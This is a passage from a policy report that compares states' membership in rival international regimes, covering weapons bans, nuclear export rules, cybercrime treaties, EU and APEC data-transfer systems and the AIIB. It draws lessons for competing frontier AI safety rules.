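The gap between members and non-members has widened since. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, up from 314 recorded in 2024, and 927 of the 2025 casualties were in Ukraine. Neither Iran nor Thailand has joined the ban. Iran used the weapons repeatedly in Israel in 2026, and Thailand used them against Cambodia in 2025, as it had in 2011. FICHL, a publisher on international criminal and humanitarian law, once noted that non-members accused of using the weapons denied it although no treaty bound them, which suggested that the ban carried some stigma even for them. That stigma may be weakening, since Thailand appeared to admit its use in July 2025. In December 2025 the United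 States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the ban, and only Russia voted with it.

Members of the cluster munitions ban may soon face a test themselves. According to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the State Department told Congress in August 2026 of a planned transfer of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through private companies. Some of those companies are Bulgarian, and Bulgaria belongs to the ban.

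### Landmines, where the strict and lenient rules coexist

Both a lenient treaty and a strict one cover antipersonnel landmines. Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons allows them if metal detectors can find them and if they either lie in marked and guarded areas or destroy and deactivate themselves. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans them altogether. Many states belong to both treaties and can comply with both by using no antipersonnel mines, because the protocol permits these mines but doesn't require them.

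The table gives examples of governments in each position. The information on production and use covers mid-2024 to October 2025 and comes mostly from *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by the campaign group ICBL-CMC.

| Position | Examples | Production and use |
|---|---|---|
| Both treaties | Most EU members, Japan, Cambodia, Ukraine | Signs of use and some private production in Ukraine; Thailand accuses Cambodia of use, which Cambodia denies |
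| Ottawa Convention only | Thailand, Indonesia | No government use reported |
| Amended Protocol II only | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, United States; the five states that left the Ottawa Convention | Extensive use by Russia; India, Russia and South Korea appear to be producing or developing mines; the United States sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024 |
| Neither | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea | Use reported in all three; Myanmar appears to be producing mines |

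All 12 states that ICBL-CMC lists as producers or potential producers are outside the Ottawa Convention, partly because governments that wanted mines had reason to stay out. But joining did change what many armies held, since 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The exceptions are Greece, which missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stocks, and Ukraine, which missed its 2010 deadline. It is harder to say how well the lenient rule has worked. For example, whether Russia's mines in Ukraine break the protocol depends on details such as markings and timers, which outsiders can seldom check in a war zone.

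For a quarter of a century, membership in the lenient treaty did not draw any state out of the strict one.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania was the first country to leave either ban. Its withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect on 6 March 2025, although it had never used, produced or stockpiled the weapons and in 2015 had been the lead co-sponsor of the first UN resolution supporting the ban. Lithuania's seven stated reasons included Russia's use of cluster munitions in Ukraine, its need for a full range of defensive weapons, and the fact that other states in the region had not followed it into the convention.

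Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, and on 1 April Finland announced that it also intended to leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so they have moved from the strict rule to the lenient one.

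The lenient protocol probably did not draw these states out of the mine ban, because it had been in force since 1998 and none of them left until after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions ban is stronger evidence, because there was no lenient protocol on cluster munitions for it to fall back on. At most, the protocol on mines may make it easier for governments to defend leaving the mine ban, since some rules on mines will still apply to them.

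The military case for leaving the Ottawa Convention was less settled than the ministers' statement suggested. Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal in January 2024, when their commander said more efficient modern weapons could do the same job. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was no current need to leave. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the convention. The threat from Russia therefore did not force states to leave, and the governments' earlier attitudes probably mattered too. Finland and Poland had joined the convention only in 2012. Estonia, Finland and Poland never joined the cluster munitions ban, and all three told the 2011 conference that they regretted the failure of the weaker protocol.

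Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention does not take effect while the state leaving is at war. In July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. It also confirmed in December 2026 that all five withdrawals had gone through. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated they will produce mines. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

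A government could abandon a frontier safety rule for similar reasons if it believed that a hostile neighbour was gaining a military advantage from AI, whether or not the government belonged to a second AI regime.

### The nuclear ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

For nuclear weapons, the stricter treaty is the newer one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-armed states, forbids other members to acquire nuclear weapons and commits all members to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, bans the weapons for every state that joins. In October 2018 the five recognised nuclear powers, including China and the United States, jointly declared that the ban contradicted the NPT and risked undermining it.

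Much of the legal argument concerns Article 18 of the ban treaty, which preserves members' obligations under existing agreements only "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". Critics conclude that the ban would override the NPT wherever the two conflicted. Defenders reply that the two don't conflict, because the NPT tolerates five arsenals without obliging anyone to own or host a nuclear weapon. The defenders seem to have the stronger argument. Even if the treaties did conflict, the Vienna Convention rules described earlier would keep the NPT in force between a state in both treaties and a state in only the NPT.

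The critics also say that the ban is weak on inspections because it does not require the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency that most NPT members have accepted. The NPT does not require the protocol either, but the ban requires members without nuclear weapons to keep at least the inspection agreements they had when the ban took effect. A member that had accepted the Additional Protocol by then would breach the ban, but not the NPT, by dropping it.

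In the five years since the ban took effect, none of its members is known to have left the NPT or given up an inspection agreement. The NPT's 2022 review conference failed to agree on a final document because Russia objected to passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, and the 2015 conference had failed before the ban existed. There is equally little evidence that the ban has reduced nuclear danger. No nuclear-armed state and no NATO member has joined, so its members have had no warheads to give up.

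The United States also urged governments that had ratified the ban to withdraw, telling them they had made "a strategic error" in a letter the Associated Press obtained in October 2020. None did, and within days the treaty reached the 50 ratifications it needed. The State Department's draft letter to its AI partners might have more effect, because the United States can withhold chips from them.

Kazakhstan has also made this kind of double commitment. It belongs to both the nuclear ban and a Russian-led military alliance, and it lets Russia test missiles at the Sary-Shagan range. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a yearly review by Norwegian People's Aid, has questioned whether this is compatible with the ban's rule against assisting other states' nuclear activities. Kazakhstan remains in both the ban and the alliance.

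### India's waiver: a rule that loosened without a rival

Strict rules also weaken when there is no competing regime. Exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions for selling nuclear material and equipment after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium for that test came from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. From 1992 the group's guidelines barred most sales to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection, except the five recognised nuclear powers. India has never joined the NPT and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors.

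On 6 September 2008 the group, which then had 45 members, exempted India from that condition. The United States had promised India civilian nuclear trade in 2005 and pressed the others to agree, and Russia and France had reactors to sell. The group works by consensus, so a single member could have stopped the waiver. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter terms, including an automatic end to the exemption if India tested another weapon. They accepted weaker terms after India restated its voluntary moratorium on testing.

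Austria, which gave way in 2008, helped to block the cluster munitions protocol in 2011. One difference is that it was one of 50 states opposing the protocol, while the last few objectors in 2008 faced the United States with little support. A veto protects a strict standard only if enough members are willing to use it together.

Supporters of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 waiver for India could point out that India had placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection by 2014. Critics answered that imported fuel left India with more of its own uranium for weapons, and that the waiver gave a country outside the NPT a benefit meant for its members. In 2010 China went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, claiming that an older agreement covered them, which others disputed. The group's guidelines still contain the general rule from which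 India was exempted. If a rival suppliers' group had existed in 2008, many people would probably have blamed it for the exception.

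## What happened when states joined rival cybercrime and internet treaties?

Members of the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, the stricter cybercrime treaty, rewrote much of a rival treaty that Russia had proposed at the United Nations. The final UN text was close to the Budapest Convention, which kept gaining members. Nobody knows yet whether states that join both treaties will behave worse, because the UN treaty has not taken effect. An earlier dispute over telecommunications rules, in Dubai in 2012, left two versions of one treaty in force and had little practical effect.

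### Russia's alternative to the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in November 2001. Its parties must outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help one another's investigations. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) reports that a state that neither belongs to the Council nor helped draft the convention needs an invitation to join. The Council first reviews the state's criminal law and human-rights safeguards, and every existing party must agree.

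Russia was a member of the Council of Europe at the time and helped draft the Budapest Convention, but never signed it. From 2004 its foreign ministry campaigned against Article 32, which lets investigators access data stored in another country without that government's permission if the data are public or someone entitled to disclose them consents. Moscow called this a threat to sovereignty. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the convention's committee, argued in Just Security in October 2025 that Russia's real reasons were that it wanted governments to control information, which most parties did not, and had little interest in effective cooperation against cybercrime. Seger is not a neutral source, but Russia's later proposals fit his account.

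China and India have also stayed out of the Budapest Convention. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo report that some governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America regard it as a European treaty that they had no part in writing. South Africa helped write it and signed in 2001, but decided not to ratify it, citing sovereignty.

Russia sent UN members its own draft cybercrime treaty in 2017. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations, with the United States and European governments opposed.

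### How the UN text came to resemble the Budapest one

The governments that lost that vote took part in the talks anyway, from 2022 to August 2024. Russia's draft would have required states to punish "incitement to subversive activity" and vaguely defined extremism, and many governments suspected it was meant to control information. The Budapest parties insisted on a narrower criminal justice treaty with human-rights safeguards.

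The Budapest Convention's members were in a good position to bargain over the UN cybercrime treaty. They could already cooperate under their own treaty, and most of the data that foreign police want is stored in the United States, so a UN treaty without them would have been much less useful. They could also take part in the negotiations, which were open to any UN member. In WAICO's Council, only members vote, and Kazakhstan is the only Pax Silica partner known to have signed up.

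At the final session Iran, with Russian support, forced seven votes trying to remove safeguards. Only about twenty states backed it each time. The chair left the additional offences Russia wanted out of the text, and in return governments agreed to negotiate a later protocol that might include some of them. The General Assembly adopted the convention by consensus on 24 December 2024.

The Council of Europe's *Conventions on cybercrime* (2024) found the two treaties "more or less identical" on most offences and on police powers. They differ mainly in who can join, what evidence members can request and how firmly they protect suspects.

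| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Council of Europe members, the states that helped draft it, and others by invitation after a legal review | Any UN member |
| Offences | Hacking, interception, damage to data and systems, forgery, fraud, child abuse material, copyright infringement | The same without copyright, plus grooming of children, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering |
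| Evidence a party can request abroad | Electronic evidence of any crime | Electronic evidence of the convention's own offences and of crimes carrying four years or more in prison |
| Safeguards | National law must give "adequate protection" to human rights; the text names the main treaties | National law must match the state's human-rights obligations; the text names no treaties |
| Status | In force since 2004 | Not in force |

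Neither treaty is stricter on every point, as their rules on evidence show. Police investigating a minor assault with a maximum sentence of two years could ask another party to the Budapest Convention for a suspect's messages, but the UN convention would give them no right to do so. The UN convention is therefore a weaker tool for police, which in this respect makes it safer for suspects.

The UN convention is vaguer on safeguards. The UN's own human rights office complained that it lists possible protections and lets each state decide when and how to apply them. A state's obligations also depend on which human rights treaties it has ratified, and China has not ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. But the convention bars states from reading it as permission to suppress free expression. It also lets a state refuse a request for help if the state has good grounds to think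 the request is meant to punish someone for their politics, race or religion. Earlier UN crime treaties had weaker protections.

Russia did get what it wanted on Article 32, because the UN convention's list of methods for obtaining evidence abroad has no equivalent. The list also leaves out the newer tools in the Budapest Convention's Second Protocol, such as direct requests to service providers for subscriber details. Budapest parties can't use those tools yet either, because the protocol needs five ratifications and had only four by June, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

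### Who has joined both

On 4 December 2026, the UN Cybercrime Convention had 96 signatories and three ratifications, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the 95 signatories as of 25 September. Forty-three of those 95, including Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, are also among the 82 parties to the Budapest Convention.

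Azerbaijan is the only state that has ratified both the UN convention against cybercrime and the Budapest Convention. The other two states that have ratified the UN convention, Qatar and Vietnam, are not members of the Budapest Convention. Kazakhstan could become another dual member. It signed the UN convention on the day it opened for signature, and its president has since signed a law ratifying it, as the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported in *Казахстан ратифицировал Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности* (2026). Its invitation to join the Budapest Convention is valid until April 2028.

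Russia, China and India have signed only the UN convention. The United States, which belongs to the Budapest Convention, joined the 2024 consensus on the UN convention but has not signed it. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo had predicted that the Trump administration's distrust of multilateral bodies and concern for free expression might keep the country out. American critics also object that some existing US agreements, including the one with China, give more grounds for refusing a request than the UN convention does.

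### Did taking part protect the stricter standard?

Council of Europe officials described the UN cybercrime convention as the most that anyone could have achieved, and they value it as a way to work with states that cannot or will not join the Budapest Convention. The EU gave a similar reason for joining the UN convention. No one has loosened the Budapest text, and fourteen states joined that convention between December 2023 and May 2026. One of them, Papua New Guinea, signed the UN convention in October 2025 and still went through the stricter Budapest admission process, acceding the following May.

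Seger credits much of this growth to the attention the UN talks brought. That is plausible, but invitations stay open for years, so some of the fourteen had probably decided to join before the talks got far.

Human-rights groups and technology companies think democracies have given legitimacy to a weaker standard. Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) accepted that democratic governments had removed bad offences from the draft, but found it shocking that they would support the rest. Campaigners fear that authoritarian governments will use the cooperation rules to pursue dissidents abroad, especially in small states with little capacity to examine requests. Microsoft warned that one article could let a government compel a visiting engineer to reveal how a company's systems work. Security researchers worry that the hacking offences could apply to their own security testing.

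Some governments seem to share these fears. More than 40 members of the Freedom Online Coalition, including the United States, warned that states could misuse the treaty for repression at home and abroad. CEPA, a Washington think tank, asked why the law-enforcement officials who negotiated the text did not share the worries of their colleagues responsible for free expression. This resembles the dispute over plant genes, in which ministries of the same government pursued different aims in different bodies.

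Several of the objections also apply to the Budapest Convention. For example, its police powers extend to any crime committed with a computer. The critics' objection about membership is stronger, because the UN convention, unlike Budapest, does not review countries before admitting them. Britain or France signing the UN convention does not change the Budapest text, but ratifying it would give governments that could never pass Budapest's review a legal basis for requests to London or Paris.

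Many of the arguments for taking part in a rival treaty are arguments for negotiating it, which a state can do without joining. The United States helped to improve the text and then did not join. A state that wants a better rival treaty may only need to take part in the talks.

The best argument for joining as well is that the parties will decide whether to adopt the promised protocol, by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals that revive much of what the negotiators left out. Russia's proposal covers extremism, criminal uses of AI and a catch-all for other harmful acts committed through computer systems. China would criminalise the deliberate spread of false information with AI. The EU, the United Kingdom, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing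 law before states add offences. The United States considers the talks premature, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. Negotiators are due to meet in Vienna in January 2027.

The 43 Budapest parties make up about 45% of the 96 signatories, so if all the signatories ratified, they could block a protocol by voting together, since a third is enough. They might not do so, because they include Azerbaijan and Türkiye as well as Norway and Canada. If Russia's allies ratify faster, the first votes could take place with few of the Budapest parties present. A protocol would not bind states that declined to join it, but adopting it would give its list of offences the UN's endorsement.

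### What the UN convention is too new to show

No state has yet made or refused a request under the UN convention. No one can therefore know whether governments will use it against dissidents, whether the safeguards will stop them, or whether Budapest parties will start to rely on its vaguer protections. Evidence of any of these could take years to appear, because police cooperation is mostly confidential and a case would first have to reach a court or the press.

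The reservations suggest that the common text overstates what states have agreed to do. Qatar excluded itself from the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, two of which the Council of Europe had singled out as improvements on the Budapest Convention. Vietnam declared that it would apply the convention through its own law and on the basis of reciprocity. All three ratifying states rejected the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Azerbaijan's limits on some offences are less worrying, since the Budapest Convention also lets a party punish damage to data only if the harm is serious. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reported in August 2026 that Russia also planned to ratify with reservations, which it had not yet published.

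Outsiders may also struggle to find out how the convention works in practice. Governments met in January 2026 to write rules for the conference of its parties but failed to agree on the role of non-governmental groups. One proposal would restrict references to the situation in particular countries. If it passes, a campaigner with evidence that a government had misused the convention might not be able to name that government at the conference.

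### The Dubai split of 2012

A much older case shows what can happen when the dissatisfied camp refuses to sign. In December 2012, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held a conference in Dubai to update the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on how national telephone and data networks connect. The treaty had last been revised in 1988, and some governments wanted to extend it to the internet.

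The union normally works by consensus, but this time the delegates voted several times. Access Now's *Brief on Outcome of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) records that 89 states signed the new regulations and 55 did not. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia were among those that refused. The proposals most threatening to an open internet had already been dropped from the text. Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WATTC-88)* explains that those states still objected that governments could read the new provisions on network security and spam as covering the internet.

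The 2012 regulations took effect in 2015 and apply between states that accepted them. The 1988 regulations still apply when either state did not accept the 2012 ones. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* had warned that the industry might face two competing regulatory frameworks.

The competition between versions of the regulations had little effect. Telephone companies already connected their networks mainly through commercial contracts, which did not depend on which version their governments had accepted. The disputed provisions were also mild, asking governments only to try to keep networks secure and limit bulk messages. States that refused to sign kept running the internet as before, and governments that wanted tighter control of their own networks could impose it without the regulations. The union's expert groups reviewed the regulations between 2017 and 2022 but could not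 agree on whether to revise them again.

The two versions coexisted easily because neither required much. Two rules on testing frontier models would coexist less easily if one imposed real costs on developers, because a company would then have a reason to care which rule its customer's government had accepted.

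## What happened when states joined rival systems for moving personal data?

Japan belongs to two rival systems for moving personal data across borders, and membership in the less strict one did not loosen its obligations under the other. Japan wrote special rules for data from the European Union, and two of them later became law for all personal data in the country. But the authorities have hardly checked whether companies follow the special rules, and in July 2026 Japan relaxed its general law to help AI developers.

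### Approving countries and approving companies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts exports of personal data so that companies cannot escape European law by moving data abroad. The easiest way to export data legally is under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. In *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.1.2019 pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2019), the Commission asked whether Japan's protection was "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. A country's rules can differ from European ones if they work in practice. The Commission also examines what access police and intelligence agencies have to the data. After a positive decision, a French company can send data to businesses in that country without further authorisation.

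The Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system approves companies instead of countries. Leaders of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, endorsed it in 2011. Approved certifiers check a company against 50 requirements. According to an APEC fact sheet, *What is the Cross Border Privacy Rules System*, a government must show that it can enforce these requirements before it joins, and nine had done so. A government may also impose stricter rules, which certified companies must still follow. CBPR sets only a minimum, so a member can also adopt European rules without breaking its commitments.

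In 2022 several members set up a Global CBPR Forum to admit governments from outside the region. According to its *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026), the Forum launched its own certificates in June 2025 with about 100 certified companies, and growth over the next nine months was 30%. By comparison, more than 5,000 companies had signed up to Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending European data to the United States, when the EU's highest court struck it down in 2020.

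Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States belong to the forum and also have EU adequacy decisions, although those for Canada and the United States cover only some companies. Japan's case is the best documented.

### A personnel file from Paris

Suppose a Japanese carmaker's French subsidiary has a personnel file recording that an engineer in Paris belongs to a trade union, and has a lawful reason under French law to send the file to headquarters in Tokyo. The subsidiary needs no further authorisation for the transfer because the EU has recognised Japan's data protection as adequate.

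In Tokyo, headquarters must follow Japan's ordinary data protection law and the Supplementary Rules, which Japan's regulator adopted in June 2018 to win EU approval. These rules are binding, and the engineer could enforce them in a Japanese court. Ordinary Japanese law did not class union membership as sensitive, but headquarters must treat it that way in a European file. Headquarters may use the file only for the purpose for which it was received. For as long as it keeps the file, it must also be able to identify it as European, for example by tagging it or storing it in a separate database.

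Headquarters then wants to send the file to a payroll company in Singapore that holds a Cross Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) certificate. Japan joined CBPR in April 2014, according to Hunton's *Japan Joins APEC Cross Border Privacy Rules System*, and its law accepts a foreign recipient that has recognition under an "international framework". If the file belonged to an engineer in Osaka, the certificate would be enough. The Supplementary Rules, annexed to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/419* (2019), leave out that option for European data.

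| Basis for sending the file abroad | Engineer in Osaka | Engineer in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer consents | Allowed | Allowed, once headquarters has explained the circumstances of the transfer |
| Japan has recognised the destination's law as equivalent (not true of Singapore) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Contract or company-group rules that protect the data | Allowed | Allowed if binding and as strict as Japanese law plus the Supplementary Rules |
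| CBPR certificate alone | Allowed | Not allowed |

The table shows the rules as they stood in 2019, leaving aside exceptions such as emergencies. The European Commission excluded the certificate because it does not bind the sender and the recipient to each other and because its protections are "clearly of a lower level". CBPR had no special protection for sensitive data, for example, and no limit on how long a company could keep data. Headquarters can still use the same payroll company if the two sign a strict enough contract. The exclusion had little effect on Japan at the time, when only two Japanese companies and 23 American ones held certificates.

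CBPR, the lighter system, is becoming stricter. From April 2027 it will have 57 requirements instead of 50, with new duties on sensitive data, children's data, risk assessment and breach notification. The changes address one of the two gaps the Commission named, but the forum's summary of them includes no limit on how long data can be kept. European pressure may have contributed, although Japan had already made breach reports compulsory under its own law.

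### From European data to all data

Under Japanese law, people used to have no right to see or correct data that a company planned to delete within six months. The Supplementary Rules removed this exemption for European data. A 2020 amendment, in force since April 2022, removed it for all data, and the regulator repealed the special rule because it was no longer needed. The amendment also extended a stricter rule on consent to transfers abroad, so companies must now tell anyone whose consent they seek which country the data will go to and how that country protects it.

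The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023) attributes this convergence partly to the adequacy decision. The Commission was judging its own policy, and the amendment came from a review that Japan conducts every three years anyway. But both changes closed gaps that the EU had identified, so some European influence is likely. Companies may also have found it easier to apply one rule to all their files than two.

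Japan did not extend the rest of its special rules for European data to domestic data. Japanese law still accepts CBPR certificates for domestic data. The 2020 amendment created a new difference by relaxing the rules for pseudonymised data, meaning data from which a company has removed names and other identifiers. After talks with the Commission, Japan added a Supplementary Rule in 2023 that lets companies use such data from Europe only for statistics.

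Compliance is much harder to judge. By the time of the European Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision for Japan* (2023), the Japanese regulator had received no complaints about the Supplementary Rules and had opened no investigations. Every company may have complied, but language may also have deterred Europeans from complaining, since the inquiry line's web page described it as available in "Japanese only". The Commission encouraged the regulator to carry out random checks. It also asked for guidance telling companies that a CBPR certificate does not cover European data, although that exclusion had been in effect for more than four years.

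The regulator has generally preferred advice to orders. In the BUSINESS LAWYERS interview *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), the legal scholar Katsuya Uga said that in twenty years the regulator had issued only one emergency order, which needs no prior recommendation.

On 10 July 2026 Japan's parliament loosened some personal data rules and tightened others. Companies may now collect personal data, including sensitive data, without consent if they use it only for statistics or AI development, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya, yapay zekayı desteklemek için kişisel verilerin kullanılabilmesini sağlayan yasayı kabul etti* (2026). The revision also lowers the threshold for orders. Draft rules would make companies publish each data-sharing deal under the consent exemption and name both parties, according to Rijo's *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data without consent*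 (2026).

CBPR probably did not cause this loosening. Japan wanted to compete better in AI, and the European Commission proposed its own relaxation of the GDPR for AI training in November 2025. If Japan's exemption turns out to cover European data, the Commission will have to decide at its next review, due around 2027, whether protection is still equivalent. For now, the Commission is offering Japan more access. The two sides have concluded talks on extending adequacy to universities and research, and they promised to intensify talks on the public sector in a joint statement that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published in May 2026.

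### Britain's renewal

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in domestic law when it left the EU, and the Commission found its data protection adequate in 2021. In June 2023 Britain became the first new associate of the CBPR forum, according to the Global CBPR Forum's *The Forum Welcomes the UK as an Associate*, and it has since renewed that status. An associate can take part without accepting certificates as a legal basis for exports. The forum's annual report lists Japan, Singapore, Bermuda and Dubai's financial centre as recognising the certificates, but not Britain. A British company therefore cannot rely on a certificate alone to send European data to a third country, so the Commission had little reason to object.

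The Commission paid more attention to Britain's own legislation. The Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 loosened several British rules, including those on automated decisions. The 2021 adequacy decisions were about to expire, so the Commission extended them by six months while it studied the act. On 19 December 2025 it renewed them until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years (European Commission, *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow*, 2025). According to an analysis from UEA Law School, the renewal reflected a judgment that continuity and trust mattered more than short-term divergence.

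Britain shows that a country can loosen its data rules somewhat and still keep its access to personal data from the EU. But that access expires unless the Commission renews it, which limits how far Britain can go. Letting access lapse is easier for the Commission than withdrawing a permanent decision from a friendly government.

### The court that cut off access

The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter than the Commission. In 2000 the Commission approved Safe Harbour, under which American companies promised to follow European privacy principles. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, an Austrian law student named Max Schrems complained about Facebook's data transfers to the United States. The court struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015, in Schrems I. It held that protection must be essentially equivalent to the EU's to count as adequate, and that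 the Commission had not shown that American law met that test.

The two governments replaced Safe Harbour with Privacy Shield in 2016, and the court struck that down too in July 2020, in Schrems II. It found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge them in court. The judgment took effect at once. Companies could still use standard contracts, but only if the recipient could honour them under American law.

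In October 2022 President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to limit surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and created a review court for complaints from abroad. The Commission approved a third arrangement in July 2023, two months after Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion for unlawful transfers. The EU's lower court rejected a challenge to the new arrangement in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

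These judgments also affected Japan. Gerlach and Keustermans (2019) note that Schrems I changed how the Commission assesses adequacy, and that Japan was the first country it assessed afterwards. If the Commission had let European data leave Japan on a CBPR certificate alone, it would have risked a third defeat in court. The United States had helped to create CBPR and was a member, but the court still struck down both of its arrangements with the EU.

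### Laws that look European

European-style data laws have spread far beyond the countries with adequacy decisions. In a 2012 study, the Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf listed ten features of European law, including an independent regulator and limits on data exports, that looser international guidelines such as APEC's did not require. The 33 laws from outside Europe that Greenleaf examined had an average of about seven of these features. By early 2023, Greenleaf counted 162 countries with a national data privacy law.

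That is good evidence that the wording of European law has spread, but it shows little about enforcement. Seychelles passed a data protection law in 2003 and never brought it into force. South Africa passed one in 2013, but companies did not have to comply until July 2021. China's 2021 law grants many of the same rights as the GDPR, but China has no regulator independent of the government, and the state keeps wide access to data. A score based on the text of these laws would miss most of these differences.

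The EU did not cause all of the spread either. A 2019 European Commission communication mentions the Indian Supreme Court's 2017 ruling that privacy is a fundamental right. That ruling put pressure on India's parliament to legislate, regardless of what Brussels wanted. India's 2023 law lets the government exempt its own agencies, which would make an adequacy decision difficult.

The GDPR seems to be enforced unevenly even inside the EU, not only in the countries that copied it. In 2025 noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, calculated from regulators' statistics that only 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023 had ended in a fine. The figure understates enforcement, because regulators can also order a company to change its conduct and many complaints are unfounded or settled.

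Japan's two converted rules are stronger evidence of a ratchet than most of what Greenleaf counts. They changed what companies owe to people in Japan, and they are part of a law with a working regulator. The 2026 revision is not known to have reversed either rule. Nobody has published a comparison of what companies did before and after the rules were converted.

### Why Japan could keep the two apart

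Japan could apply different rules to European data because a company can record where a file came from. A personnel file usually has one source, unlike the crop varieties in the international gene banks, and a tag can stay with it. Tagging becomes harder once a company removes names or merges files. Under the 2023 rule, pseudonymised data from Europe therefore always remains personal data, so a company cannot remove the European protection by removing names.

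The EU also had enough to offer Japan. Its market has about 450 million people, and the adequacy decision came days before a trade agreement between the two took effect. In return, Japan had to adopt five short rules for a limited class of data, and it could stay in CBPR.

Finally, Japan had reason to believe that it could lose access. The Commission has never on its own initiative withdrawn an adequacy decision because protection was weak, but the court has struck down two after complaints by one person. The threat is strongest against a change in the law, which the Commission and campaigners can read. It is much weaker against a company in Tokyo that sends untagged European files to a certified partner, because someone would first have to discover the transfer.

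## What happened when borrowers and allies joined China's development bank?

Most US allies joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2015 against Washington's advice, and the bank then adopted safeguards much like the World Bank's. This is the closest parallel to the AI rivalry, because China proposed a new institution in a field where an American-led one was dominant, and Washington treated joining it as taking sides. Some researchers have found that older lenders asked less of borrowers that could turn to China instead. Others disagree, and the evidence mostly concerns economic and political reforms rather than protections for people living near new roads or dams.

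### Washington's campaign of 2015

Xi Jinping proposed the bank in October 2013 to finance infrastructure in Asia. American officials objected, partly over standards. In March 2015 Treasury Secretary Jack Lew questioned whether the bank would protect workers and the environment and deal properly with corruption. If it did not, the World Bank might have to relax its own rules to keep borrowers.

Britain announced on 12 March 2015 that it would join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and France, Germany and Italy followed within a week. The bank had 57 founding members, including Australia and South Korea, while the United States and Japan stayed out. European governments argued that they could shape its rules better from inside, but their influence was limited. China put up $29.8 billion of the initial $100 billion in capital, according to U.S.-China Nexus Podcast's *The State of the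 Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2024). China holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which need a 75% majority.

No country had to leave the World Bank to join the AIIB. The AIIB's founding treaty opens membership only to members of the World Bank's main lending arm or of the Asian Development Bank, so every state that joined already belonged to an older lender. Washington dropped its public opposition once the AIIB existed. During Xi's state visit in September 2015, the two governments agreed that new lenders should meet the "existing high environmental and governance standards". The United States had lost the argument over membership but got a Chinese promise on standards, the issue it had complained about. It never made allies choose between the two banks, whereas the State Department's draft letter would make its AI partners face such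 a choice.

### Fewer conditions at the older lenders

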